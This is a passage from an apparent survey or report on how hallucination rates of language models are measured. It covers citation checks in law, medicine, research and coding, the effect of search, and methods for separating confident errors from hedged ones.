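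These percentages can be compared directly, unlike the colours in the AA-Omniscience chart. The rate in structural engineering is almost double that in AI. The published test statistics (χ² = 2,603.5 and Cramér's V = 0.193) imply a sample of about 70,000 references. Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The value of 0.193 shows that the field clearly made a difference, and a larger one than the way the request was framed (0.115), but the field alone does not predict very well whether a given reference was sound.

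*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* explains the difference by saying that models see more AI papers in training because many are free online, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The order of the four fields fits this explanation, but four data points can't rule out many others. For instance, real papers in subscription journals may also be harder for a checker to find, which would inflate the measured rate in the same fields. Supplying a reference is also a different task from answering a factual question. A model could know the load limits of a steel beam and still invent the paper it cites for them, so this ranking may not hold for short questions in the same fields.

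### English sources, one question writer and no search

All the questions in the original AA-Omniscience set are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to other languages and cultures. This probably matters most in law and parts of business, where the right answer depends on the country, and less in subjects such as anatomy. A good score on American cases is weak evidence that a model can answer questions about German tax law.

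Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write, filter and revise every question could favour OpenAI's models, if the phrasing suits models from the same family. GPT-5 did tie for the highest accuracy in November 2025, but its net score was poor, and its accuracy could equally be due to its factual knowledge. Having several companies' models write the questions, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, would help to show which explanation is right. The grader could similarly favour models from its own family. It was originally a Google model, but Artificial Analysis has used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna since August 2026.

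Models take the test without search, although many people now use them with it. Jackson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model needs background knowledge to search well. They give the example of a question about "MCP" whose context clearly points to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Still, search would probably help more in some subjects than in others. Software documentation is mostly free to read online, while much legal and medical material is behind a paywall, so the model that answers legal questions best from memory may not be the best once every model can search.

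## Long answers in law, medicine, research and software

A lawyer who asks a model whether testimony is admissible usually wants a page of argument with supporting cases. No single reference answer can cover everything such a page might say. Researchers therefore tell the model to cite a source for each factual claim, split the reply into single claims, and compare each claim with its source. In *HALLUHARD* (February 2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues tested models this way in law, research and medicine, and used a different method for software.

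### Questions and follow-up questions

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. Fan and colleagues had a model write 50 more from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them. In one example, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that, the night before the assault, the mechanic said he was leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model has to explain whether the court can admit this testimony.

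GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations and half had more than 1,000. All dated from 2023 or earlier, so they were probably in the models' training data. GPT-5-mini also wrote the medical questions, in the style of a written exam, from public guidelines such as those of NICE, which advises the health service in England.

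The coding questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a method for sharing updates among the computers in a cluster. If a model can produce only three real names, its answer must either state that the list is incomplete or include two invented libraries.

Each conversation has three turns. A second model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and writing a follow-up question after each of the first two replies. Every question asks the model to cite sources within the text. Because the follow-ups depend on earlier replies, two tested models that start from the same question may end up answering different ones, which makes the conversations more realistic but the comparison slightly less controlled.

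To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and drew five claims from each reply. With three replies per question, that gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each subject. Drawing the same number of claims from every reply also stops long replies from dominating the result. In coding, they ran all 200 questions and judged each of the 600 replies as a whole. The published rates therefore rest on 500 of the 950 opening questions.

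### Two checks on each claim

One model extracts claims from each reply, each pairing a statement with a reference. Another model then searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence, and can open whole web pages and PDFs. SAFE, an older and widely used checking program, uses only the snippets on a page of search results. A dose in a table of a long guideline will rarely appear in a snippet, so SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported.

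The model grader then decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = claims that fail at least one check / claims extracted and verifiable

Fan and colleagues give an example about SimpleQA, the test of short questions. A model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The reference passes the first check but the claim fails the second, so a reader who only confirmed that the paper existed would have missed the error.

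This rate differs from the share of false claims in two ways. A true statement attached to the wrong source fails the second check, and a false statement passes if the cited web page contains the same error. The first is probably much more common, since a model working from memory can easily reproduce a fact correctly but attach the wrong source. HalluHard's rates therefore probably overstate how often the models' statements are false. Still, a true statement with a useless citation means extra work for a lawyer or a scientist.

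The total excludes claims without a reference, so a model could lower its rate by leaving its weakest statements uncited, although it is prompted to cite everything.

The coding check is different. A function name that looks invented may be one that the reply itself defined a few lines earlier, so checking isolated claims would produce false alarms. GPT-5-mini, with web search, instead reads the whole reply and looks for three kinds of invention:

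| Kind | Example from Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Installing something that does not exist | A command to install "pandas-pro", an invented package |
| Importing something that does not exist | Importing "dataframe" from NumPy, which has no such component |
| Calling a function that does not exist | Calling "read_jsonl" in pandas, which has no such function |

A coding reply counts as a hallucination if it contains even one fabrication, so the coding rate is per answer. The rates for law, medicine and research are per claim.

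### The rates by subject

Fan and colleagues report these percentages, with each model at its default level of reasoning:

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
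| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the table describes the generation of late 2025.

Without search, every model did far worse in research and medicine than in law. The legal questions may be easier to support from memory, because bar exams test settled rules and the leading cases on those rules appear in many textbooks. The details of one clinical guideline, or of a paper cited only ten times, appear in far fewer places. This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't separate it from others.

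Coding appears to have the lowest failure rate of the four fields, and its gap with law is larger than it seems because the coding figure counts replies with at least one failure, while the legal figure counts failed claims. If each of Opus 4.5's legal replies contained five claims, and each claim had an independent 44.8% chance of failing, about 95% of the replies would contain at least one failure. Even if the failures were concentrated in as few replies as possible, the share would be 45%, compared with 25.7% in coding. However, the coding check detects only invented names, so code that calls real functions but gives the wrong result passes.

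The average in the last column weights each subject equally and mixes the two kinds of rate, so although it is useful for ranking models, it doesn't estimate the probability of any particular event.

Larger models generally hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Most of that improvement came from law and coding. In medicine, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had nearly the same rate, at 92.7% and 92.8%.

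### What search repairs

Search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and made its rates nearly equal across the four subjects, all between 29% and 33%. The big gap between law and medicine without search was therefore largely due to differences in what the model could recall. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates still varied widely with search, from 15.8% in coding to 52.6% in research, so search doesn't remove the differences between subjects for every model.

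Search didn't lower hallucination rates everywhere. Opus 4.5's rate in coding rose by about three points and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in law rose by about two, but both increases are small enough to be chance.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately. A source fails the first check if it doesn't exist or the model gets its details wrong. The last column below is the overall rate minus the rate of those failures, or how often a model cited a real source that did not support the claim.

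| Model | Source fails | Content unsupported | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | About 47% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | About 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | About 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | About 23% |

Both models mostly stopped inventing references once they could search. However, GPT-5.2 Thinking attached unsupported claims to real papers about as often with search as without it. Many of its claims that had cited invented papers now cited real ones, but nearly half of its claims with a real source were still not supported by that source. Opus 4.5 made this kind of error half as often with search.

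Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, most research papers are PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have cited papers after seeing only an abstract or a search result. Second, Claude cited many more encyclopaedic sources than GPT, which more often cited research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. A scientist who needs the original study might prefer the paper even if it requires more checking.

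Without search, the rates of failed references were 28.1% and 38.6%, within the range of 26.6% to 50.1% that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found across four academic fields. One measurement divides by claims and the other by references, but they suggest a similar scale of problem for models that cite from memory.

How to check a model's work depends on whether the model can search. Looking up each reference catches a large share of the failures when a model works from memory, but almost every reference can be found when it has search, so the checker has to read the source to find the errors.

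### Longer conversations and more reasoning

In law, research and medicine, models produced more failed claims in later turns. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier errors. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. A user who spots an invented case early would probably do better to start a new conversation than to continue the old one, although HalluHard did not test this.

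In coding, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. The conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer chances to fabricate. The direction of the trend therefore seems to depend on the task, and a rate measured on single questions could be too low for one subject and too high for another.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how much of this they do. On the legal questions, the effect varied by model:

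| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | Not reported |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on improved GPT-5.2 considerably, but raising the reasoning level from low to medium made it worse. Opus 4.5 barely changed with reasoning on. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, with averages of 76.8% and 75.8% respectively.

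The results are mixed partly because more reasoning led to longer and more detailed replies. GPT-5.2's legal answers cited 647 different references with no reasoning and 920 with high reasoning effort. More references give the model more chances to be wrong, so the error rate per claim can fall while the number of errors per reply stays about the same.

### Obscure facts and imaginary ones

High rates in HalluHard could mean that models invent freely, or that precise answers about obscure sources are hard to give. To investigate, Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions on arts, geography, history, research and science. In arts and research, they used identical wording to ask about real but obscure items and about artworks and papers they had made up. The real items included works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

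The models abstained more often when the item was imaginary and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues propose that the training data contains nothing about an invented title, so the model has no basis for an answer and abstains. The data contains a little about an obscure paper, which gives the model some chance of guessing right, and as Kalai and colleagues argued, accuracy scores reward guessing.

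The experiment showed no clear dependence on subject, but with only 50 questions in each category, it could easily have missed a difference of ten points. Still, the result raises the possibility that research and medicine have high rates in the main table because their questions rest on rarely discussed documents. Legal questions about obscure local rulings might score just as badly.

### Legal research from memory and with a database

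Earlier work on law supports that reading. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200,000 queries about American federal court cases to each model. The models could not use search. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. These figures are out of date, but the pattern within them is still informative.

Some of the tasks were simple, such as naming the judge who wrote an opinion. Others required legal understanding, such as saying whether two cases agree, and on that task the models did little better than guessing. The models made fewer errors about the Supreme Court, whose decisions newspapers and textbooks discuss at length, than about the district courts, where most federal cases begin and few people outside the case read the ruling. A single rate for "law" would depend heavily on which courts and tasks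 were tested.

To reduce hallucinations, legal publishers offered products that retrieve documents from a legal database before the model writes, and some publishers advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that promise on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the first version of the study, points out that the companies had not precisely defined "hallucination", which made their claims hard to assess.

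Magesh and colleagues graded each reply on two scales. One was whether it was correct, incorrect or a refusal. The other was whether its citations supported it. They then sorted the replies into three groups:

| Group | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct, with citations that support it |
| Incomplete | A refusal, or a correct reply without supporting citations |
| Hallucinated | Incorrect, or citing a source that does not support the claim |

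Magesh and colleagues, like HalluHard, count a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. Unlike HalluHard, they judged each reply as a whole and divided the number of replies with hallucinations by the total number of questions.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. Retrieval therefore helped a good deal, but it didn't come close to eliminating hallucinations in any of the products.

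Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had hallucination rates of 17%, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately because most of its replies were incomplete. Excluding incomplete replies, roughly a fifth of Lexis+ AI's replies were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

Many of the errors concerned real law. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. Searching for the case would confirm that it exists but would not by itself show that the answer was out of date. Retrieval can encourage this kind of error because a database holds overruled decisions along with those still in force.

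The first version of the study dates from 2024, and the products have changed since. HalluHard offers a partial update, because most of its legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' set. General-purpose models with web search failed on 33.0% and 35.6% of their legal claims. These figures aren't directly comparable to Westlaw's 33%, because they are shares of claims, and the corresponding share of replies would be higher.

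### Summaries and answers in medicine

Medical uses of language models fall into two kinds, with very different error rates. In one, the model summarises something a clinician can check, such as a consultation transcript. In the other, it answers a question from its own knowledge or from what it finds online.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) measured hallucinations in notes that models had written from medical consultations. Clinicians read 12,999 sentences from these notes and marked 1.47% as containing content the consultation did not support. They judged 44% of these errors to be major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

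At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one invented statement if the errors were independent. Asgari and colleagues also found an omission rate of 3.45%. Omissions can mislead a doctor even when a note contains no fabrications, and a hallucination rate does not count them.

HalluHard's medical questions belong to the second kind. One asks for the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, including their mechanism, typical targets and examples, according to authoritative guidelines. Opus 4.5 failed on 85.6% of its claims without search and 29.2% with search.

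Hallucination rates depend heavily on the task, as the gap between 1.47% and 85.6% shows. A model can write a summary using only the transcript it is given, but to answer a question about guidelines it needs the right fact and the right document, and it may have neither in memory. The grading standards also differed. Clinicians compared the notes with one known text, while HalluHard's grader had to find each source and failed any claim with the wrong one. Averaging the two rates into a single "medical hallucination rate" would not accurately describe either use.

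### Ordinary ChatGPT prompts

Most people don't ask for inline citations to clinical guidelines. To estimate how often a model is wrong in daily use, OpenAI has measured errors on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. It publishes such results in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. AIgazine, a technology news site, reported these figures from the card for GPT-5.2:

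| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A model grader with access to the web checked the replies. The test covered thousands of prompts.

AIgazine describes GPT-5.2's improvement as roughly 30% to 40%, but the size depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of GPT-5.2's gain only reversed that decline. Compared with GPT-5, incorrect claims fell by 27% and replies with a major error fell by 21%.

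A person who asks 20 such questions a day would get a reply with a major error about once a day, even though only 0.8% of claims were incorrect. If every major error is one of those incorrect claims, the average reply must have contained at least seven claims.

HalluHard reports a hallucination rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking of 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. The lower figure is nearly 50 times the rate of incorrect claims that OpenAI reported on ChatGPT-style prompts. Three differences explain at least part of the gap. Fan and colleagues chose subjects that depend on obscure facts, whereas many everyday questions are about things that thousands of web pages explain. They required a citation for every claim, which few users do. They also counted unsupported claims as hallucinations, while OpenAI's figure covers incorrect ones.

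Hallucination rates in long answers can depend heavily on the topic. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a rate of around 1% without search on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5's rate on HalluHard was 71.8%.

Hard tests exaggerate ordinary risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic". The tests concern harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to a test of obscure citations. The card also warns against comparing safety scores from different cards, because the questions and graders change. That is a good reason not to compare GPT-5.2's 0.8% directly with a figure from a later card.

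An average over ordinary prompts can hide a serious problem in a subject that rarely comes up. Suppose 1% of the claims in ChatGPT's replies were legal citations, and 40% of those were wrong. These errors would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. A lawyer would need a separate rate for law, measured on the kind of question that lawyers ask.

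## Separating confident from hedged false answers

In the rates so far, a false answer counts the same whether it was stated confidently or as a guess. Separating the two requires judging each answer's wording as well as its truth.

### Coding one answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the claim that answers the question, such as "the farm was in Polk County".
2. Find any expression of doubt that applies to that claim.
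3. Code the wording as hedged or confident.
4. Cross the code with the grade for truth, so that each attempted answer is right and hedged, right and confident, wrong and hedged, or wrong and confident.

Step 2 is the hardest. The reply "The farm was in Polk County, though I am not sure of its exact size" hedges only the size, so the claim about the county is confident. A good test is whether someone who later learned the county was wrong could fairly say they had been warned about it.

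Simple word lists miss some hedges and flag some sentences that aren't hedged. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list suited to its own material, which includes "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably", "likely" and "uncertain". A match doesn't count if "not", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. On the Arkansas farm question, this list would miss "I am not certain, but I think it was Polk County", because the list contains neither "I think" nor "not certain". It would also flag "the tenants could buy the farm", where "could" refers to a legal right.

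*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model instead of a word list to extract hedges. The prompt includes examples that few lists would contain, such as "1964 is what comes to mind". Another example begins "I'm almost certain I'm wrong, but maybe", which a program that searched for "certain" would mistake for confidence. The prompt also has the model extract "I know for a fact", so someone still has to sort the phrases that express doubt from those that express confidence.

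### Two numbers to report

The confident error rate combines the two judgements:

confident error rate = error rate × share of wrong answers with no hedge

If the error rate is a share of attempted answers, the confident error rate is too. For example, a model that gets 40% of its attempts wrong and hedges a quarter of those errors has a confident error rate of 30%.

A model could bring this rate down to zero by putting "I think" in front of everything it writes. A second number guards against that:

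value of a hedge = P(wrong given hedged) − P(wrong given unhedged)

P(wrong given hedged) is the proportion of hedged answers that are wrong. Subtracting the proportion of unhedged answers that are wrong gives the difference in error rate between the two groups. If the difference is zero, the hedges don't help the reader decide which answers to doubt. The difference can't be calculated for a model that hedges everything, because there are no unhedged answers to compare.

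### Disclaimers on long answers

Suppose a model writes a legal memo with 30 claims, 3 of them false, and ends it with "please verify everything above". If this disclaimer counts as a hedge on every claim, the memo contains no confident fabrications; otherwise it contains three. It is better not to count the disclaimer, because it applies equally to the 27 true claims and doesn't help the lawyer find the false ones.

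Now suppose the model drops the disclaimer and writes "I think" before only four claims, two of which are false. Half of the hedged claims are wrong, compared with 1 in 26 of the others (about 4%), a difference of 46 percentage points. The memo then has two hedged fabrications and one confident one, and a lawyer who checks only the hedged claims will find two of the three errors.

Some hedges fall between these cases. For example, "I am unsure about the three dates below" covers several claims but specifies which ones, so it seems reasonable to count it as a hedge on each date.

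Breaking a long answer into single claims can also delete a hedge. "The farm may have been in Polk County" easily becomes "the farm was in Polk County" in a list of extracted claims. A coder who sees only that list will mark the claim as confident, so coders need to see the original sentence.

### Five models, with and without the subject of the question

Sadi and colleagues provide the fullest measurement of this kind. They asked each of five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, and the other left out the main subject but kept the same reference answer. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

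The models were told to answer accurately and concisely. The instructions didn't mention confidence because the study was about unprompted hedging. Asking for concise answers may have discouraged some hedging.

The models answered almost all of the complete questions. When the subject was missing, they asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, and otherwise picked a subject and answered. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. In 469 cases, a model answered both forms of the same question. It got the complete form right and the shortened one wrong in 97 of these cases, and the reverse happened in only 20.

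The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of answers of each kind:

| Wording | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| All attempts | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

Most of the wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, by 23.8 percentage points, but 40% of unhedged answers were still wrong. A user who discarded every hedged answer would therefore lower the error rate only from 44% to 40%, and would lose 72 correct answers.

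Sadi and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.56. This is the probability that, if someone picks one wrong answer and one right answer at random, the wrong one has the more doubtful wording. Ties count as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the wording always identifies the wrong answer. With only two codes, hedged and not hedged, the calculation works out as follows:

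- In 22% of pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge.
- In 8% of pairs, only the right answer has one.
- In the other 70%, the two answers have the same code.

Adding half the ties to the 22% gives about 0.57. The published figure is slightly lower because it uses three codes. Most of the weakness comes from the ties, since the models hedged so rarely that the wording gave no information in most pairs.

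Splitting the answers by the form of the question shows what happened when information was missing:

| Measure | Complete question | Subject missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, share of attempts | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with no hedge | 77.7% | 72.7% |
| Confident error rate, share of attempts | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| Confident error rate, share of all questions | 29.9% | 25.1% |
| Wrong, if hedged | 63.5% | 64.4% |
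| Wrong, if not hedged | 35.2% | 48.5% |
| Value of a hedge, in percentage points | 28.3 | 15.9 |

The confident error rate rose from about 30% to 38% of attempts, mainly because the models made more errors. They hedged a slightly larger share of those errors, but that difference could be chance. Confident errors fell as a share of all questions because the models often asked for clarification instead of answering. The rate per attempt matters to someone who already has an answer, and the rate per question matters to someone deciding whether to ask the model vague questions at all.

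Hedges also became less useful for identifying wrong answers when the question was missing its subject, because unhedged answers were wrong much more often than before, while hedged answers were wrong about as often. The model stated which subject it had assumed, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%).

### Models that differ more in wording than in accuracy

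The same method gives a confident error rate for each model, with both forms of the question combined:

| Model | Error rate | Wrong answers with no hedge | Confident error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 80.9% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 80.0% | 37% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 42% | 82.5% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 41% | 71.3% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43% | 60.8% | 26% |

Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 had nearly the same error rate, but Nemotron's confident error rate was eight points higher. A ranking by errors alone would place Nemotron slightly ahead. With fewer than 240 attempts per model, the small differences in error rate could easily be chance, though the gap in hedging between Nemotron and Gemma is less likely to be. None of the five is a leading commercial model, so the figures don't show how often Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 would hedge an error.

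### Specialist and general questions

Sadi and colleagues divided their questions into 78 general and 64 specialist ones. The models got 57.4% of their specialist answers wrong and 34.0% of their general ones, and the gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points for every model. They report wording by correctness and question form but not by subject, so they don't give a confident error rate for specialist questions. If models hedged more in unfamiliar fields, the confident error rates for specialist and general questions could be closer than the overall error rates suggest.

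The label "specialist" is also doubtful. Of the 64 questions, 34 come from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These questions are hard because the popular answer is wrong, not because few people know the subject. Another 28 are on clinical knowledge, and only 2 are on law.

The error rates on complete questions vary greatly within each group:

| Source of the questions | Group | Error rate |
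|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General | 18.4% |
| School geography | General | 64.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Specialist | 45.3% |
| Clinical knowledge | Specialist | 58.3% |
| Professional law (2 questions) | Specialist | 55.6% |

The models did worst on school geography, largely because of a fault in the test. The geography, clinical and legal questions come from a multiple-choice exam, and 14 of them referred to answer options that the models weren't given. Without those 14, the error rates were 54.5% for specialist questions and 28.6% for general ones, so the faulty questions don't explain the gap between the groups. The gap may come from the choice of sources, since the comparison is largely between trivia and a mix of misconceptions and clinical questions. It therefore can't show how subject knowledge alone affects errors.

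### How much the coding could change

Of all wrong answers, 75.3% were coded as unhedged, made up of 73.2% "qualified" and only 2.1% "assertive". Sadi and colleagues put "likely" together with plain statements in the "qualified" code, and they acknowledge that "unhedged" therefore includes some weak hedges. If "likely" counts as an expression of doubt, the true share of confident errors is probably lower than 75.3%.

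Evidence from another study suggests that "likely" should not share a code with plain statements. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports the accuracy of claims that two models offered "as far as I know", grouped by the wording they used:

| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: claims | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
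| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

Answers with "I believe" or "likely" were less accurate than answers with no hedge word, by 17 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. These two expressions were grouped together, so the result doesn't show the accuracy for "likely" alone, but it suggests that mild hedges carry information that the three-level code loses.

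Whether "I believe" and "likely" count as hedges can change the results a great deal. If they do, 59% of Llama's wrong claims were unhedged, compared with 83% if they don't. For Qwen, which used these words less, the shares are 86% and 93%. Two studies of the same Llama replies could therefore agree on which claims were wrong and still report shares more than 20 points apart.

Qwen's results also show that a hedge can be informative even if it marks few of the errors. Its "not sure" claims were wrong 72% of the time, compared with 41% for claims with no hedge word. But "not sure" claims were so rare that they made up only about 7% of its wrong claims.

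The result also depends on who does the coding. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, kappa for wording was 0.498 on the first attempt and reached 1.0 only on the second, and a different pair of raters might draw the line elsewhere. If they recoded one in ten of the 390 unhedged errors as hedged, the unhedged share would fall from 75% to 68%, and the confident error rate from 33% to 30% of all attempts. The finding that most errors were unhedged would still hold, but small differences between models might not.

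Reclassifying 247 replies as abstentions had a larger effect, because 238 of them were replies to questions with the subject missing. Without the correction, the error rate on those questions would have been as high as 68% instead of 52%. The original labels could also have distorted the hedging results, since a coder could easily mistake "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" for a hedged answer.

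### How graders file a hedged guess

Most tests record only whether an answer is correct, so their rules decide whether a hedged guess counts as an error at all. The table applies three sets of rules to four replies to the farm question, where the right answer is Faulkner County:

| Reply | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | Sadi and colleagues' codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was in Polk County." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect, qualified |
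| "It was likely in Polk County." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect, qualified |
| "I think it was in Polk County." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect, hedged |
| "I do not know, but it could have been Polk County." | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect, hedged |

The AA-Omniscience grade in the last row follows the "fake barns" example from Jackson and colleagues. They define "not attempted" as applying only when the model gives no answer. This definition fits their other example, in which the model declines to state the heating value of coal coke without checking a source. It fits the "fake barns" reply less well, because that reply offers two names and a reader might well believe one of them.

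This rule removes some hedged errors from the count, which raises the share of counted errors that are stated confidently. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 right. Of its 100 false answers, 75 are plain statements, 15 begin with "I think", and 10 begin with "I do not know, but it could have been".

| Measure | Guess after "I do not know" counts as incorrect | The same guess counts as not attempted |
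|---|---|---|
| Error rate, share of attempts | 50% (100/200) | 47% (90/190) |
| Wrong answers with no hedge | 75% (75/100) | 83% (75/90) |
| Confident error rate, share of attempts | 37.5% (75/200) | 39.5% (75/190) |
| Confident error rate, share of all questions | 37.5% (75/200) | 37.5% (75/200) |

Only the last row stays the same, because neither the number of plain false statements nor the total number of questions depends on how the grader classifies a hedged guess. Reporting that version would help researchers compare tests with different rules.

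The prompt matters as much as the grader. The AA-Omniscience prompt leaves little room for hedging, while *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instructs the model to express any uncertainty by hedging its one-sentence answer precisely. The same model could have a much higher confident error rate under the first prompt than under the second, even though its knowledge is unchanged.

### When doubt under another wording changes the label

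Kim and colleagues judge a model's confidence from its replies to many versions of the same question. They developed this method after an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however the model worded it, and most of the rest were about unfaithfulness to a source. In a survey of 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

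Their method starts with a question that the model fails to answer correctly. They then vary the phrasing, the instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, without adding any hints. The full set of replies determines the label:

| Label | Rule | Counts as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one version gets a correct answer | Yes |
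| Expressed uncertainty | No version gets a correct answer, and at least one gets an admission of uncertainty | No |
| Confabulation | Every version gets a wrong answer with no admission of uncertainty | Yes |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two". They know that it was Noah's ark but fail to use that knowledge.

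Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They first used three instructions that asked only for the answer, and then added a fourth, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain:

| Label | Three answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
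| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

These models would thus admit uncertainty at least once on most of the questions they never got right, if the instructions allowed it. This fits the earlier finding by Kalai and colleagues that their models gave fewer false answers when the prompt stated a penalty for errors. Persistent confident errors seem to depend heavily on the prompt's instructions, at least in small models.

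The fall from 36% to 4% does not mean that users see fewer confident errors. Suppose a model gives an unhedged "Polk County" to the farm question and every paraphrase of it, but says "I don't know" once when the instructions invite it to. Kim and colleagues label the question "expressed uncertainty", so it no longer counts as a hallucination. But a user who asked the original question would still get a confident false answer, and no sign that the model would have admitted doubt under another prompt.

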